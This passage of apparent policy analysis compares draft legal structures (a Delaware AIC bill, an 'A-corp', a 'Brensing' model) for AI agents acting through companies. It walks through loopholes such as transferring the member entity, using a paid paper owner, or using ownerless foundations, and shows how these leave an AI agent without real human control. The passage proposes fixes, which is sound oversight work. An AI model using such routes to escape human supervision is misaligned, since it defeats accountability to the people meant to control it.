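The committee would probably refuse such an application, but Ana could wait until it had admitted Compass and then transfer Ana Maps. The draft regulates transfers of the member's interest in the AIC, but selling or giving away the member itself is a different transaction. Compass would still have a human representative for people to contact, but the draft does not make that person liable for its debts. The Secretary of State could suspend the test if she found out and thought the arrangement harmful.

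Delaware could close most of this gap without rewriting the bill, because the committee can add its own admission requirements. The committee could require applicants to name the humans who ultimately control the member and to get approval before that control changes.

The A-corp is stricter, because identifiable humans must own it. If lawmakers applied that rule through every layer of companies, neither a foundation nor a charity could be the owner, so Ana would have to choose between a charitable archive and an A-corp. The rule would not stop her from paying a student $500 to be the owner on paper. Authorities could find the student easily, but the student might have no money and no idea how to stop the agent.

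Brensing requires humans to control the holding structure, and a foundation could meet that requirement. Ben, Clara and Emil could do so by running a Swiss foundation that owned Map Operations, as long as they really supervised the AI. A Panamanian foundation with a memberless LLC as its council would not qualify. Brensing's structure therefore allows some holding entities that have no owner, and whether it works depends on how carefully somebody checks what the people running them are doing.
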